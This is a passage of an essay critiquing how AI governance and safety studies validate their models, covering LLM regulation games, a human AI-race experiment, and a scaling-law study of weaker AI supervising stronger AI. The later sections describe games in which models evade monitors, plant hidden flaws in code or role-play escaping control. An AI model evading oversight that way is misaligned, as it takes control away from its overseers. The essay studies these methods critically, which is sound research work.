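Repeating the game also affected the two models differently. In many other games, players cooperate more when they meet the same partners again, because they can reward and punish one another. When GPT-4o played the roles, developers and regulators instead started out cooperative and then became less so, while users showed little trust throughout. When Mistral Large played them, cooperation fell at first and recovered after a few rounds.

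Finally, the researchers gave one player at a time a personality, for example by making the user risk-averse, the developer aggressive or the regulator strict. They used conditional trust and cheap enforcement, where the theory predicts cooperation and GPT-4o had cooperated. With personalities added, most combinations ended in distrust, unsafe development and lax regulation for both language models. Buscemi and colleagues see this as a hint that fixing personalities makes results more repeatable. A short description of one player was often enough to reverse GPT-4o's result, so the outcome depends on wording that has no counterpart in the theory.

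### The case for the method

The researchers give several reasons for using language models. Data on the effects of AI regulation are scarce, and they argue that policymakers cannot wait for more. Other researchers have suggested that language models might reproduce human behavior because they learned from human writing. The models can also take on personalities and respond to earlier events, both of which are awkward to express in equations. Buscemi and colleagues add that their game is unusual enough to be missing from the training data, so the agents could not just repeat a known solution. They also treat the choice of language model as comparable to the choice of a human sample, which can also change an experiment's result.

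These are reasonable grounds for trying it. But even if this game was not in a model's training data, a great deal of game theory was, including the principle that a player should take an option with a higher payoff in every case. For the regulators that never enforced, GPT-4o would choose the higher-payoff option whether real regulators neglect their duties or perform them diligently. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, as it was for the 5,000 simulated developers.

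Disagreement between the games and the theory is also hard to interpret. Buscemi and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement they found. The agents may have picked up a bias from their training data, such as a general mistrust of institutions, or they may capture real complications that the theory leaves out. For instance, they suggest that GPT-4o's mixed results reflect the partial trust in AI that people report in surveys, and the contrast between cautious and lax AI companies. They call these interpretations hypotheses for later work to test. The games can't show which explanation is right, because they include no real people, companies or agencies.

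The two papers also use the comparison in opposite directions. Balabanova and colleagues use language models to supplement the theory, while Buscemi and colleagues say they compare the agents with the theory partly to "validate and interpret" the agents. Neither comparison can count as validation, because neither the theory nor the agents had independent evidence behind them.

These games offer a useful robustness check on the copying rule, because the language models choose in some other way. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, run a similar check without language models. In their game, users can repeatedly pay to check on a developer, and trusting means checking less often. They first let players copy one another, then let each player learn by trial and error from its own payoffs. They call their findings "further corroborated" by the second method.

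Results from both methods support keeping the cost of checking low, but how low it must be depends on how the players learn. When the learners tried a random strategy 1% of the time, developers turned to unsafe systems once each check cost 2, but when the learners did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers still chose safety at that cost. To know how low the cost must be, a policymaker would need to find out how real users and companies learn. Both methods use the same payoffs, so their agreement is not evidence that those payoffs are right. Bashir and colleagues recommend that future work include empirically grounded models of human trust.

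Buscemi and colleagues also want to know how AI agents would behave if companies or governments used them to help write rules. For that question, the language models are the system under study rather than stand-ins, so watching them gives direct evidence. Buscemi and colleagues found that two models react in opposite ways to the same incentive, which is a practical warning for this use, and they caution against automating governance. But both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and an agency would have to repeat the tests with the system it meant to use, on tasks more realistic than choosing a letter.

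### How other simulations validate their agents

Researchers have also used language models to simulate social media, epidemics, markets and wars. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed how such studies check their results. In an agent-based model, many simulated individuals follow rules, and their behavior produces a collective pattern. Critics had long complained that the rules reflected the modeler's intuitions. Language models may make these individuals more lifelike, and Larooij and Törnberg examined whether they also lead to better validation.

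The later journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), describes the selection in more detail. A search of the Scopus database on March 27, 2025 returned 209 papers, and the reviewers checked reference lists for more. They kept studies in which several language-model agents influence one another and the aim is to reproduce human social behavior. They excluded studies meant only to have agents complete tasks, as well as surveys and general software frameworks, which left 35 papers. One person classified them, which the reviewers acknowledge as a limitation.

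Of the 35 papers reviewed in the preprint, 14 compared the simulation with well-known social patterns as a main method of validation, 12 relied on the judgment of people or other language models, and 12 compared it with human data. Some used more than one method. Fifteen rested entirely on subjective checks, and 22 had only subjective checks as their main evidence. Such a check might be researchers arguing that their agents' behavior looks familiar, or GPT-4 rating how believable other agents are. Larooij and Törnberg also found that most studies relied on a single run and that none did the necessary sensitivity analysis.

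Even the comparisons with human data often tested the wrong thing. Many social media simulations are meant to predict the effects of a new ranking algorithm, which depend on when and how users react to one another, but researchers checked whether the agents' posts read like human posts. The reviewers conclude that language models may make validation harder, because it is hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer and because its answers vary from run to run. They also warn of "data leakage". Language models are trained on social science literature, so a familiar pattern in a model's behavior may come from published findings instead of the simulation. They do not consider the problem hopeless, and they see promise in agents that can handle stories and shared meanings, which older models could not.

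The journal version sets out a minimal standard for good practice. The evidence should concern the outcome or mechanism the model is meant to address, and it should come from human data or preregistered experiments, not from plausibility alone. The results should hold over several runs, with some checks of the key parameters where possible. The regulation games do fairly well on this last point, since they cover two language models and a range of payoffs, but they have no human data, only a comparison with the theory.

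Simulating a population with language models is also difficult. The model in *Trust AI Regulation?* requires players who differ, because a better strategy cannot spread until a player tries it. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioral diversity among researchers' concerns about language-model agents. A hundred copies of GPT-4o may behave much more alike than a hundred companies do.

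Language-model agents have behaved like people in some comparisons. Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated the discussion site Reddit and tested whether an early like or dislike on a comment leads others to follow. Larooij and Törnberg report that the agents showed this herd effect, but more strongly than people do. Such agents could correctly predict the direction of an effect and still mislead anyone who needs its size. Other studies in their review compared agents with earlier human results in trust games and in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. These games are closer to the regulation games, though the people who played them were not running a company or an agency.

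A similar test of the regulation games would have people and language models play for the same payoffs, and would compare how often each group adopts, complies and enforces. Researchers have already had people play a related game about a race between AI developers. But participants would still be responding to payoffs that the researchers chose. Researchers would have to examine the budgets of actual agencies to learn whether a regulator's funding rises with the use of AI and whether it falls when the regulator neglects its work.

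## An AI race game played by people

People have played a game that represents a race between AI developers, and the theory behind it is older than the regulation games. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled the race to work out when competition leads developers to skip safety work and when regulation would help. In 2026, one of the modelers and a colleague published an experiment in which pairs of people played a version of the race for money. Their preregistered predictions failed, and they then built a new version of the model that fits the data.

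### How the race works

Two developers compete over *W* rounds of development. In each round they share a benefit *b* from the products they already have, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but it risks a setback in which it loses all its earnings. The probability of a setback is *p* for a developer that is always unsafe and *p*/2 for one that is unsafe half the time. A regulator may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing in that round.

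A developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. Strategies spread through the same copying rule as in the regulation games.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two safe developers tie and get half the prize each. Two unsafe developers also tie, but they finish *s* times as fast, so they earn *s* times as much per round if they avoid a setback. Both do better by being safe when 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 33%.

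Safe behavior spreads only at a much higher risk, because an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. In units of the prize per round, a safe developer earns 1/2 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *p*)*s* against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, safe developers earn more on average only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% when *s* is 1.5.

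Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off safe, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues find that regulation helps in this range. Above 78%, developers choose safety anyway, and below 33%, forcing them to be safe lowers their average payoff. With five developers in the race, the upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and takes the prize. In a long race, the benefits from each round matter more than the prize. Safe strategies then usually spread without regulation, and at some levels of risk it is better in the model to encourage developers to take more risks.

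All these comparisons count only the developers' payoffs. One extension lets a setback damage the rival developer too, but nobody outside the race can be harmed. The 33% threshold is therefore not the risk above which the public would want safety.

In The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, members of the team used the model to recommend that regulators focus on "AI sprints", and warned that regulating "AI marathons" could stifle them. They cited the simulation as evidence. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a project that began in 2023, set out to test such predictions on people.

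### The experiment and its failed predictions

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the paid-study website Prolific, and 340 of them finished. Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

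In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever had moved further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything earned in the race. This risk was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, so with a maximum of 60%, a winner who was unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing it all.

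The maximum risk was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. The 2019 model's thresholds don't apply exactly, because unsafe players in the experiment did not finish sooner and the prize was smaller relative to the other earnings. Repeating the calculation with the experiment's payoffs gives a threshold of about 66% for players who are always safe and 59% for conditionally safe ones. Since 60% is close to these thresholds and 90% is far above them, the theory implies much more safe play at 90%.

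Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the study in May 2024, a month before they began collecting data. Preregistration means filing the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that researchers can't adjust them to suit the results. They predicted that people would choose safety more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also predicted that people's general willingness to take risks would affect how often they chose the unsafe option, and that this effect would be stronger at 90%. They measured this willingness by having each person choose one of six gambles.

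The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% of the time at 90%. The two groups were so similar that even a drop of ten percentage points is unlikely, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of a statistically significant difference. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play either. If anything, people who chose riskier gambles played slightly more safely.

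After participants behaved differently from the model, the researchers updated it, and the new version implied a clearer difference at lower risks. They added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%, and these participants were unsafe 64.0% of the time. A simple comparison finds this group significantly less safe than each of the other two, but only just (*p* ≈ 0.049 for each after correction for multiple tests). One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.

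This third group was a real test of the updated model because its results could have contradicted the model. But it was a weak test, since almost any theory in which risk deters people would predict the same direction. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers ran the 10% condition later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% at 60% risk and 43% at 90%. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and accounted for paired players influencing each other, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

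### What the players seemed to respond to

Fernández Domingos and Han could no longer rely on their registered predictions, so they looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis is normal, but its results need more caution. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64% chance of getting at least one result below the usual 5% threshold. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which deals with similar experiments on language models, notes that there is no "test set" to hold out "when the experiment is the evaluation". Stating the hypothesis in advance partly makes up for not having one.

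The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward. They estimate how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. A coefficient of *x* multiplies those odds by *e*^*x*.

The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. In the fullest model, the coefficient for the opponent's last move is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002), so an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. This would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The estimate applies to players who were safe in the last round and about level in the race. The pattern fits other researchers' findings from repeated prisoner's dilemma games, where people often copy their partner's last move.

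However, the researchers' preregistered regression, which allows each pair to have its own overall tendency toward unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). So part of the pattern may come from some pairs being more unsafe throughout, rather than from players reacting to each other. A player's own last move has no clear effect in the main regressions, but in the preregistered one an unsafe move makes another unsafe move by the same player less likely.

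People whose first choice was unsafe were more likely to make unsafe choices later. The coefficient is 0.291 (*p* < 0.05) in the simplest regression that includes the first choice, but it falls to 0.217 and is no longer statistically significant in the fullest one.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, each further step ahead cuts the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without the first-round choice in the model, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (*p* = 0.113). Both coefficients apply only when both players were safe in the previous round. In the other cases, the effect is the sum of the position coefficient and the relevant interaction terms.

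| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 |

After making an unsafe move, players are more likely to be unsafe again if they are ahead and less likely if they have fallen behind. Decisions that follow a player's own unsafe move are more common than those that follow a safe one, since participants were unsafe in more than half of their decisions. A player's position is also hard to separate from their general tendency to be unsafe, because the only way to get ahead in this game is to be unsafe more often than the opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects. Even the fullest model leaves most of the variation between decisions unexplained.

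### Changing the model to fit

Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with four strategies. Three come from the 2019 model. The fourth is unsafe in the first round and then copies the opponent, as many participants seemed to do. The model's two adjustable parameters are β, the strength of selection in the copying rule, and the mutation rate μ, the chance that a player switches strategy at random.

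With a β of 2, which the researchers use as their reference value, the model is far from the data.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe play in the model with strong selection | Unsafe play by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Very frequent | 64% |
| 60% | Very frequent, just before a sharp drop | 56% |
| 90% | Almost none | 56% |

The researchers therefore raised the mutation rate to 0.05, to allow for noisier behavior, and found that a β of 0.01 fit best. They report that the model "reproduces the treatment effect". But they had chosen the strategies after studying these participants, and β to match these three groups. This is calibration, like fitting gravity to the basketball drops, so the match can't also serve as a test of the model.

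At the fitted β of 0.01, payoffs have only a weak effect on which strategies players copy. A player has a 52.5% chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 points more, and even an advantage of 100 points, the whole prize, raises this only to 73%. At a β of 2, an advantage of 10 points would make copying practically certain. Small biases add up over many rounds of copying, so payoffs still affect the fitted model's predictions. But if β were zero, the model would predict exactly 50% unsafe play at every level of risk, because each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped. The participants' rates of 56% to 64% are not far from that.

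The original theory was interesting because it predicted that incentives would push developers firmly toward one kind of behavior. The model fit the results better when the researchers made incentives matter much less, a setting called weak selection. But their explanation of the results still relies on strong selection, where unconditional unsafe play wins at low risk, the new strategy wins at intermediate risk, and conditional safety wins at high risk. Under weak selection, the strategies stay much more mixed. The model also can't explain why falling behind would make people less safe, because none of its strategies responds directly to race position.

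Fitting a model to data can sometimes provide strong evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an example by the philosopher Colin Howson, in which someone draws many tickets from an urn and estimates the proportion of black ones. The draws support the estimate very well, even though it was calculated from them, because there is good reason to believe that they work as assumed and only the proportion is unknown. The race model's form is also in doubt. Nobody knows whether people choose among these four strategies, and the participants had little opportunity to spread them by copying, because each ran a single race and saw only one opponent's earnings.

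Roberts and Pashler argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a good fit means little unless readers also know which results the theory could not have fitted. Economists have a way to measure this, which *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) calls restrictiveness. The analyst generates many artificial datasets and checks how closely the model can fit them. If it fits nearly all of them, its fit to the real data is little evidence for the model. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) finds that models that fit real data similarly well can differ substantially in how much they rule out.

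For the race model, an analyst could generate thousands of sets of three percentages and look for the β and μ that best fit each set. The model would probably fail to match sets in which unsafe play rises with risk, since in the model more risk only makes unsafe play less attractive. But even without a model, most people would have expected unsafe play to fall slightly as risk rises. The score would also depend on which artificial results the analyst treats as possible, and *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) describes that choice as free.

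### An experiment that could validate the new model

For a proper test, researchers would keep the four strategies, β and μ as they are and change one of the model's other inputs, such as the size of the prize or the speed of unsafe development. They would publish the model's predicted percentages before recruiting anyone, and would also have to say how large an error would count as failure. The new conditions should be ones where the model's predictions differ from those of simpler models, such as one that assumes people are unsafe 58% of the time whatever the payoffs. Running all conditions at the same time and assigning people to them at random would avoid the differences in nationality.

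To test whether falling behind makes people less safe, the researchers could start randomly chosen players one step behind. To test whether competition matters at all, they would need some participants to develop a product without a rival. All three groups in the experiment faced the same competition, so the paper's advice to reduce competitive pressure goes beyond what it tested. The experiment also did not compare short races with long ones, so it did not test the earlier advice about sprints and marathons on people.

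Researchers can also measure the copying rule directly instead of adjusting it until the totals match. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 16. They recorded 5,760 decisions to keep or change a strategy in the groups where each student kept the same four neighbors. They estimated a β of 1.2, with payoffs in euros, from the payoff differences behind these decisions. Players still switched about a quarter of the time when all their neighbors were using the same strategy as they were. A mutation rate of 0.05 seems low by comparison. However, β depends on the units and the stakes, so the value for the race game has to come from people who play several races and can see what others' strategies earned.

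### From online participants to AI companies

Success in all of these tests would validate the model for people playing this game. Whether the results carry over to another setting, such as a company, is a question of external validity, and a company's situation is very different. The participants were 28 years old on average and played for a few pounds. Each made decisions alone, knew the exact payoffs and faced one rival for a few minutes. A company has customers, regulators, a reputation to protect and managers who disagree, and it does not know the probability of a disaster.

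Only a winner of the game could suffer a setback, so a player who stayed half a step behind was safe no matter how many risks they had taken. An AI company in second place can still cause an accident, and other people may bear most of the harm. The 56% to 64% rate of unsafe choices is therefore not an estimate of how often companies cut corners.

There is still a good case for such experiments. Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to different levels of risk, but they can assign people in a game. Teesside University points out that similar experiments have already helped researchers study climate risk and social dilemmas. Participants can also behave in ways that contradict the theory, which simulated developers can't. They are at least people with something to gain or lose, unlike language models given the same roles. The game gave the theory favorable conditions, because it used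 the theory's payoffs and every participant had to pass a test of understanding them. When a large change in risk makes no visible difference even under those conditions, a modeler needs a reason to expect one in a company.

One possible reason is that companies have far more at stake and employ specialists to study their incentives, so they may respond to payoffs more strongly than people playing for £2. If so, a β of 0.01 would be wrong for companies and the original prediction might be right. This objection is fair, and running the race with managers from AI companies would begin to test it. Better evidence would come from the companies' conduct, such as whether they shorten safety testing after a rival releases a new system, or from field experiments like those economists have run on audits. But the finding that people copy an unsafe rival comes from the same online participants, so anyone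 who dismisses the failed prediction because those participants are unlike companies must also dismiss that finding.

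## A model of weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones

Language models can provide direct evidence about how well one AI system supervises another, though they are doubtful stand-ins for companies and regulators. Researchers want that evidence because AI systems may do work that people can't check unaided. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker supervisors, human or AI, supervise more capable AI systems. Some models of scalable oversight are purely mathematical. For example, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out how to interpret feedback from a person who has misjudged what an AI system did. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead had language models supervise one another in four games, then used the results to estimate how often supervision would succeed against much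 more capable systems.

### Elo ratings and the central assumption

Engels and colleagues call the supervisor the Guard and the system trying to evade it the Houdini. They rate both with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the Houdini's. A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%.

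The researchers give each model two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, chosen to fit the win rates between all pairs of models. They measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

The central assumption connects a model's general ability rating to its game rating. Below some level of general ability, a model can't really play the game, so its game rating stays flat. Above that level, the game rating rises by a fixed number of points for each point of general ability. At some higher level, the model plays as well as the game allows, and the rating is flat again. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real gains may not be linear.

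This structural assumption sets the shape of the curve and also makes general ability the only thing that determines how well a model supervises or evades supervision. Under this assumption, two models with the same Arena rating should do about equally well, even if one has been specially trained to spot lies.

### What a counting game can validate

To validate the curve, Engels and colleagues used a variant of Nim. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers had the programs play each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and leveled off once models found the winning strategy, with some deviations, mostly among the weaker models.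 In their summary of the paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers call this "A Simple Validating Experiment".

The label is partly fair. The language models did not have the theory built into them, as the 5,000 simulated developers did, so their ratings could have followed a different pattern. This counts as validation by Balci's test, but only of a claim about how language models play a counting game.

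The result has little bearing on supervision. Counting to 21 has a perfect strategy, so ratings have to level off once models find it. Nobody knows whether there is a perfect way to hide or find flaws in a program. The game also involves no secrets or deception. Its ratings would level off whether or not skill at deception does, so the likelihood ratio for the claim about supervision is close to 1.

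The researchers also assumed that ratings never level off when they calculated their main estimates, the success rates for the four supervision games. These estimates therefore leave out the upper flat part, which the counting game was best suited to show.

### Four supervision games

The table shows Engels and colleagues' results for each game. The success rates are estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability, with the number of supervision steps that works best.

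| Game | The Guard's task | How game ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret opponent among them | Both rose, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge's rose, the debaters' stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer checks a program for a hidden flaw | Both rose, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
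| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep control of an AI system in a fictional company | The Guard's rose, the Houdini's was mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate of the four games, but that rate is only 1.7 percentage points above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. Random players almost never win the other games, so the four rates aren't directly comparable. The debate estimate also depends on the questions used. The judge's rating rose with general ability on three of the four question sets tested, but was mostly flat on the other.

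In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because they were better at writing flaws that worked. Reviewers were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a more capable model had written it. The rising line therefore reflects programming skill more than stealth, and Houdinis will stop gaining from that skill once their flaws nearly always work, which makes the 10.0% estimate look too pessimistic. However, the researchers note that the flaws were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, so the estimate may look too optimistic for that reason.

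Wargames is the furthest from measuring real supervision. A third language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated the story and judged at the end whether the AI system had escaped, so the results show what Gemini treated as plausible in a story. Gemini also reused material, with the same invented scientist appearing in 12% of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

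### Supervision in several steps

A weak supervisor may do better by supervising the strongest system through intermediate models rather than directly. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target system.

Suppose that a model's ratings as Guard and as Houdini both rise by one point for each point of general ability. The target is *A* points above the first Guard in general ability, and its rating as Houdini is *D* points above the Guard's rating. With *n* equal steps, the formula for the chance that every step succeeds is

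*P* = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *A* + *A*/*n*)/400))]^*n*

In one of the paper's examples, *A* is 500 and *D* is 300, so a Guard is rated 200 points higher than a Houdini of equal general ability. This makes small steps easy.

| Steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |
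| 4 | −75 points | 61% | 14% |

Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but more steps have to succeed. Two steps work best in this example, though supervision still fails 82% of the time.

The 18% figure is 43% multiplied by 43%, which is correct only if the two steps are independent. They might not be. If success depended mainly on whether the supervision method works at all, both steps would tend to succeed or fail together. With perfect correlation, the two-step figure would be 43%. At the other extreme, if the second step succeeded only when the first failed, the figure would be zero. The success rates of the individual steps aren't enough to determine where the two-step figure falls between zero and 43%.

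The best number of steps also depends on whether the steps are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, adding steps always helps in this example, and overall success approaches 76% as the steps get very small. In that case, a developer who used the formula to choose the number of steps would get the wrong answer.

No one seems to have directly measured how successive steps are correlated, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 language models judge the same claims and checked how often two models accepted the same false one. If each model accepts a false claim with probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The average correlation was about 0.25 for the models' written answers. The same formula applies to two successes, so a correlation of 0.25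 would raise the two-step figure from 18% to about 24%. This is only an illustration, because two models judging one claim are not two successive steps of supervision.

Positive correlation between errors makes a chain more likely to succeed, since every step has to succeed, but it makes a second supervisor less useful as a backup. Suppose one supervisor misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the second supervisor misses only claims that the first also misses, the figure is 5%.

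Using models from different families helped little in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

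### Can a supervised model be trusted?

Nested oversight also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy supervisor once another model has successfully supervised it. None of the four games tests this assumption. Identifying the Mafia player does not make that player honest, and finding a hidden flaw does not stop the model from hiding another. In practice, a developer would have to retrain the model and then check whether the training had worked.

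A little doubt about this is enough to change the conclusion. In the example above, suppose a model that has passed the first step is trustworthy with probability *t*, and an untrustworthy one always lets the next model through. The probability of success over two steps is then 18% times *t*, so two steps are worse than one if *t* is below about 82%.

Engels and colleagues measured single steps and never ran such a chain. They instructed the same models to play either Guard or Houdini. They acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors better or worse, and that instructing a model to deceive is less realistic than training it to. They could not train the many proprietary models in their study this way.

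### From measurements to a 400-point gap

The researchers measured how often each model beat each of the others in a single game. They list 14 models, with Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, and ran most of the games between February and April 2025.

They then fitted the game ratings to these win rates and fitted lines to the ratings. For each game, they chose between a straight line and versions with flat parts, using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters.

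The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the weakest and strongest models tested were only 274 points apart. Dividing the gap into steps doesn't avoid this, because even if the first Guard is the weakest model tested, the target has a rating of 1503, 126 points above the strongest model tested.

The possible error grows with distance beyond the tested range. Suppose the model predicts that a Guard will win 10% of the time, but beyond that range the Houdini's rating rises by half a point less per point of general ability than the fitted line implies. The Guard would then win about 14% of the time at 126 points beyond the range, and about 47% at 726 points beyond it, which corresponds to a 1,000-point gap. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* reports that success falls to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but a modest change in one slope could overturn that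 result.

Researchers could now test part of the extrapolation. In the ranking that Arena (2026) published on November 22, the top model had a rating of 1,527, 150 points above the strongest model in the study, though ratings from different years may not be exactly comparable. Researchers could use the fitted lines from 2025 to predict how current models will do in the same games, and then play the games. This would test the lines out of sample, but not the assumptions about independence and trust.

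### Why the researchers wanted numbers

Engels and colleagues point out that other dangerous technologies have numerical safety standards. They say the United States requires fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours and a yearly chance of nuclear reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000. By contrast, most assurances about nested oversight had been qualitative.

Engels and colleagues call the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI system the Compton constant. The name comes from a story, which they describe as apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton and colleagues estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In their example, if developers repeat nested oversight once a year and it has a 10% chance of failing each time, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 6.6 years. This again assumes that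 the attempts are independent.

In May 2025, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, urged AI companies to calculate this probability themselves. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer quoted him on why companies should do the same: "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'."

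He has a point, since people who give a number have to state their assumptions, and the number can turn out to be wrong. But aviation authorities can compare their target with past accidents, and there is no similar record for superintelligent AI. The failure rates for Backdoor Code and Wargames at a 400-point gap are also about 90%, but they describe simple games and can't support a claim about losing control of real systems. The paper itself is more cautious and proposes using the method to estimate that risk after researchers have applied it to more realistic settings.

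### Newer experiments on debate

Later debate experiments by other researchers bear on several of the model's assumptions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides evidence on whether general ability determines how well supervision works. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer without a critic.

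Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of the five pairings of models they tested. In two pairings, the debater could solve about 9 percentage points more of the programming problems than the judge could. Debate raised the judge's score by 14 points in the pairing of Qwen3.5 models but made no clear difference in the pairing of gpt-oss models. The researchers found that two narrower conditions predicted when debate would help. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

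Results with AI supervisors may not apply to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both groups in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited 507 people across five versions of the experiment and chose them so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help.

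The results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both began with about 85% accuracy. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are further evidence against predicting success from a single measure of ability. Claude Sonnet 4 was still more accurate after its decline than people were after their improvement, so the results don't show that people make better judges.

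Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate works on judges who already have strong opinions. Their judges were 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19, who assessed factual claims about it. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage over a single adviser was clear for people with mainstream views but not statistically significant for skeptics. AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. This seems to conflict with Carro and colleagues' results, but it compares final scores, while their main finding concerns how much judges improved. The debaters in the COVID-19 study could also cite reference sources.

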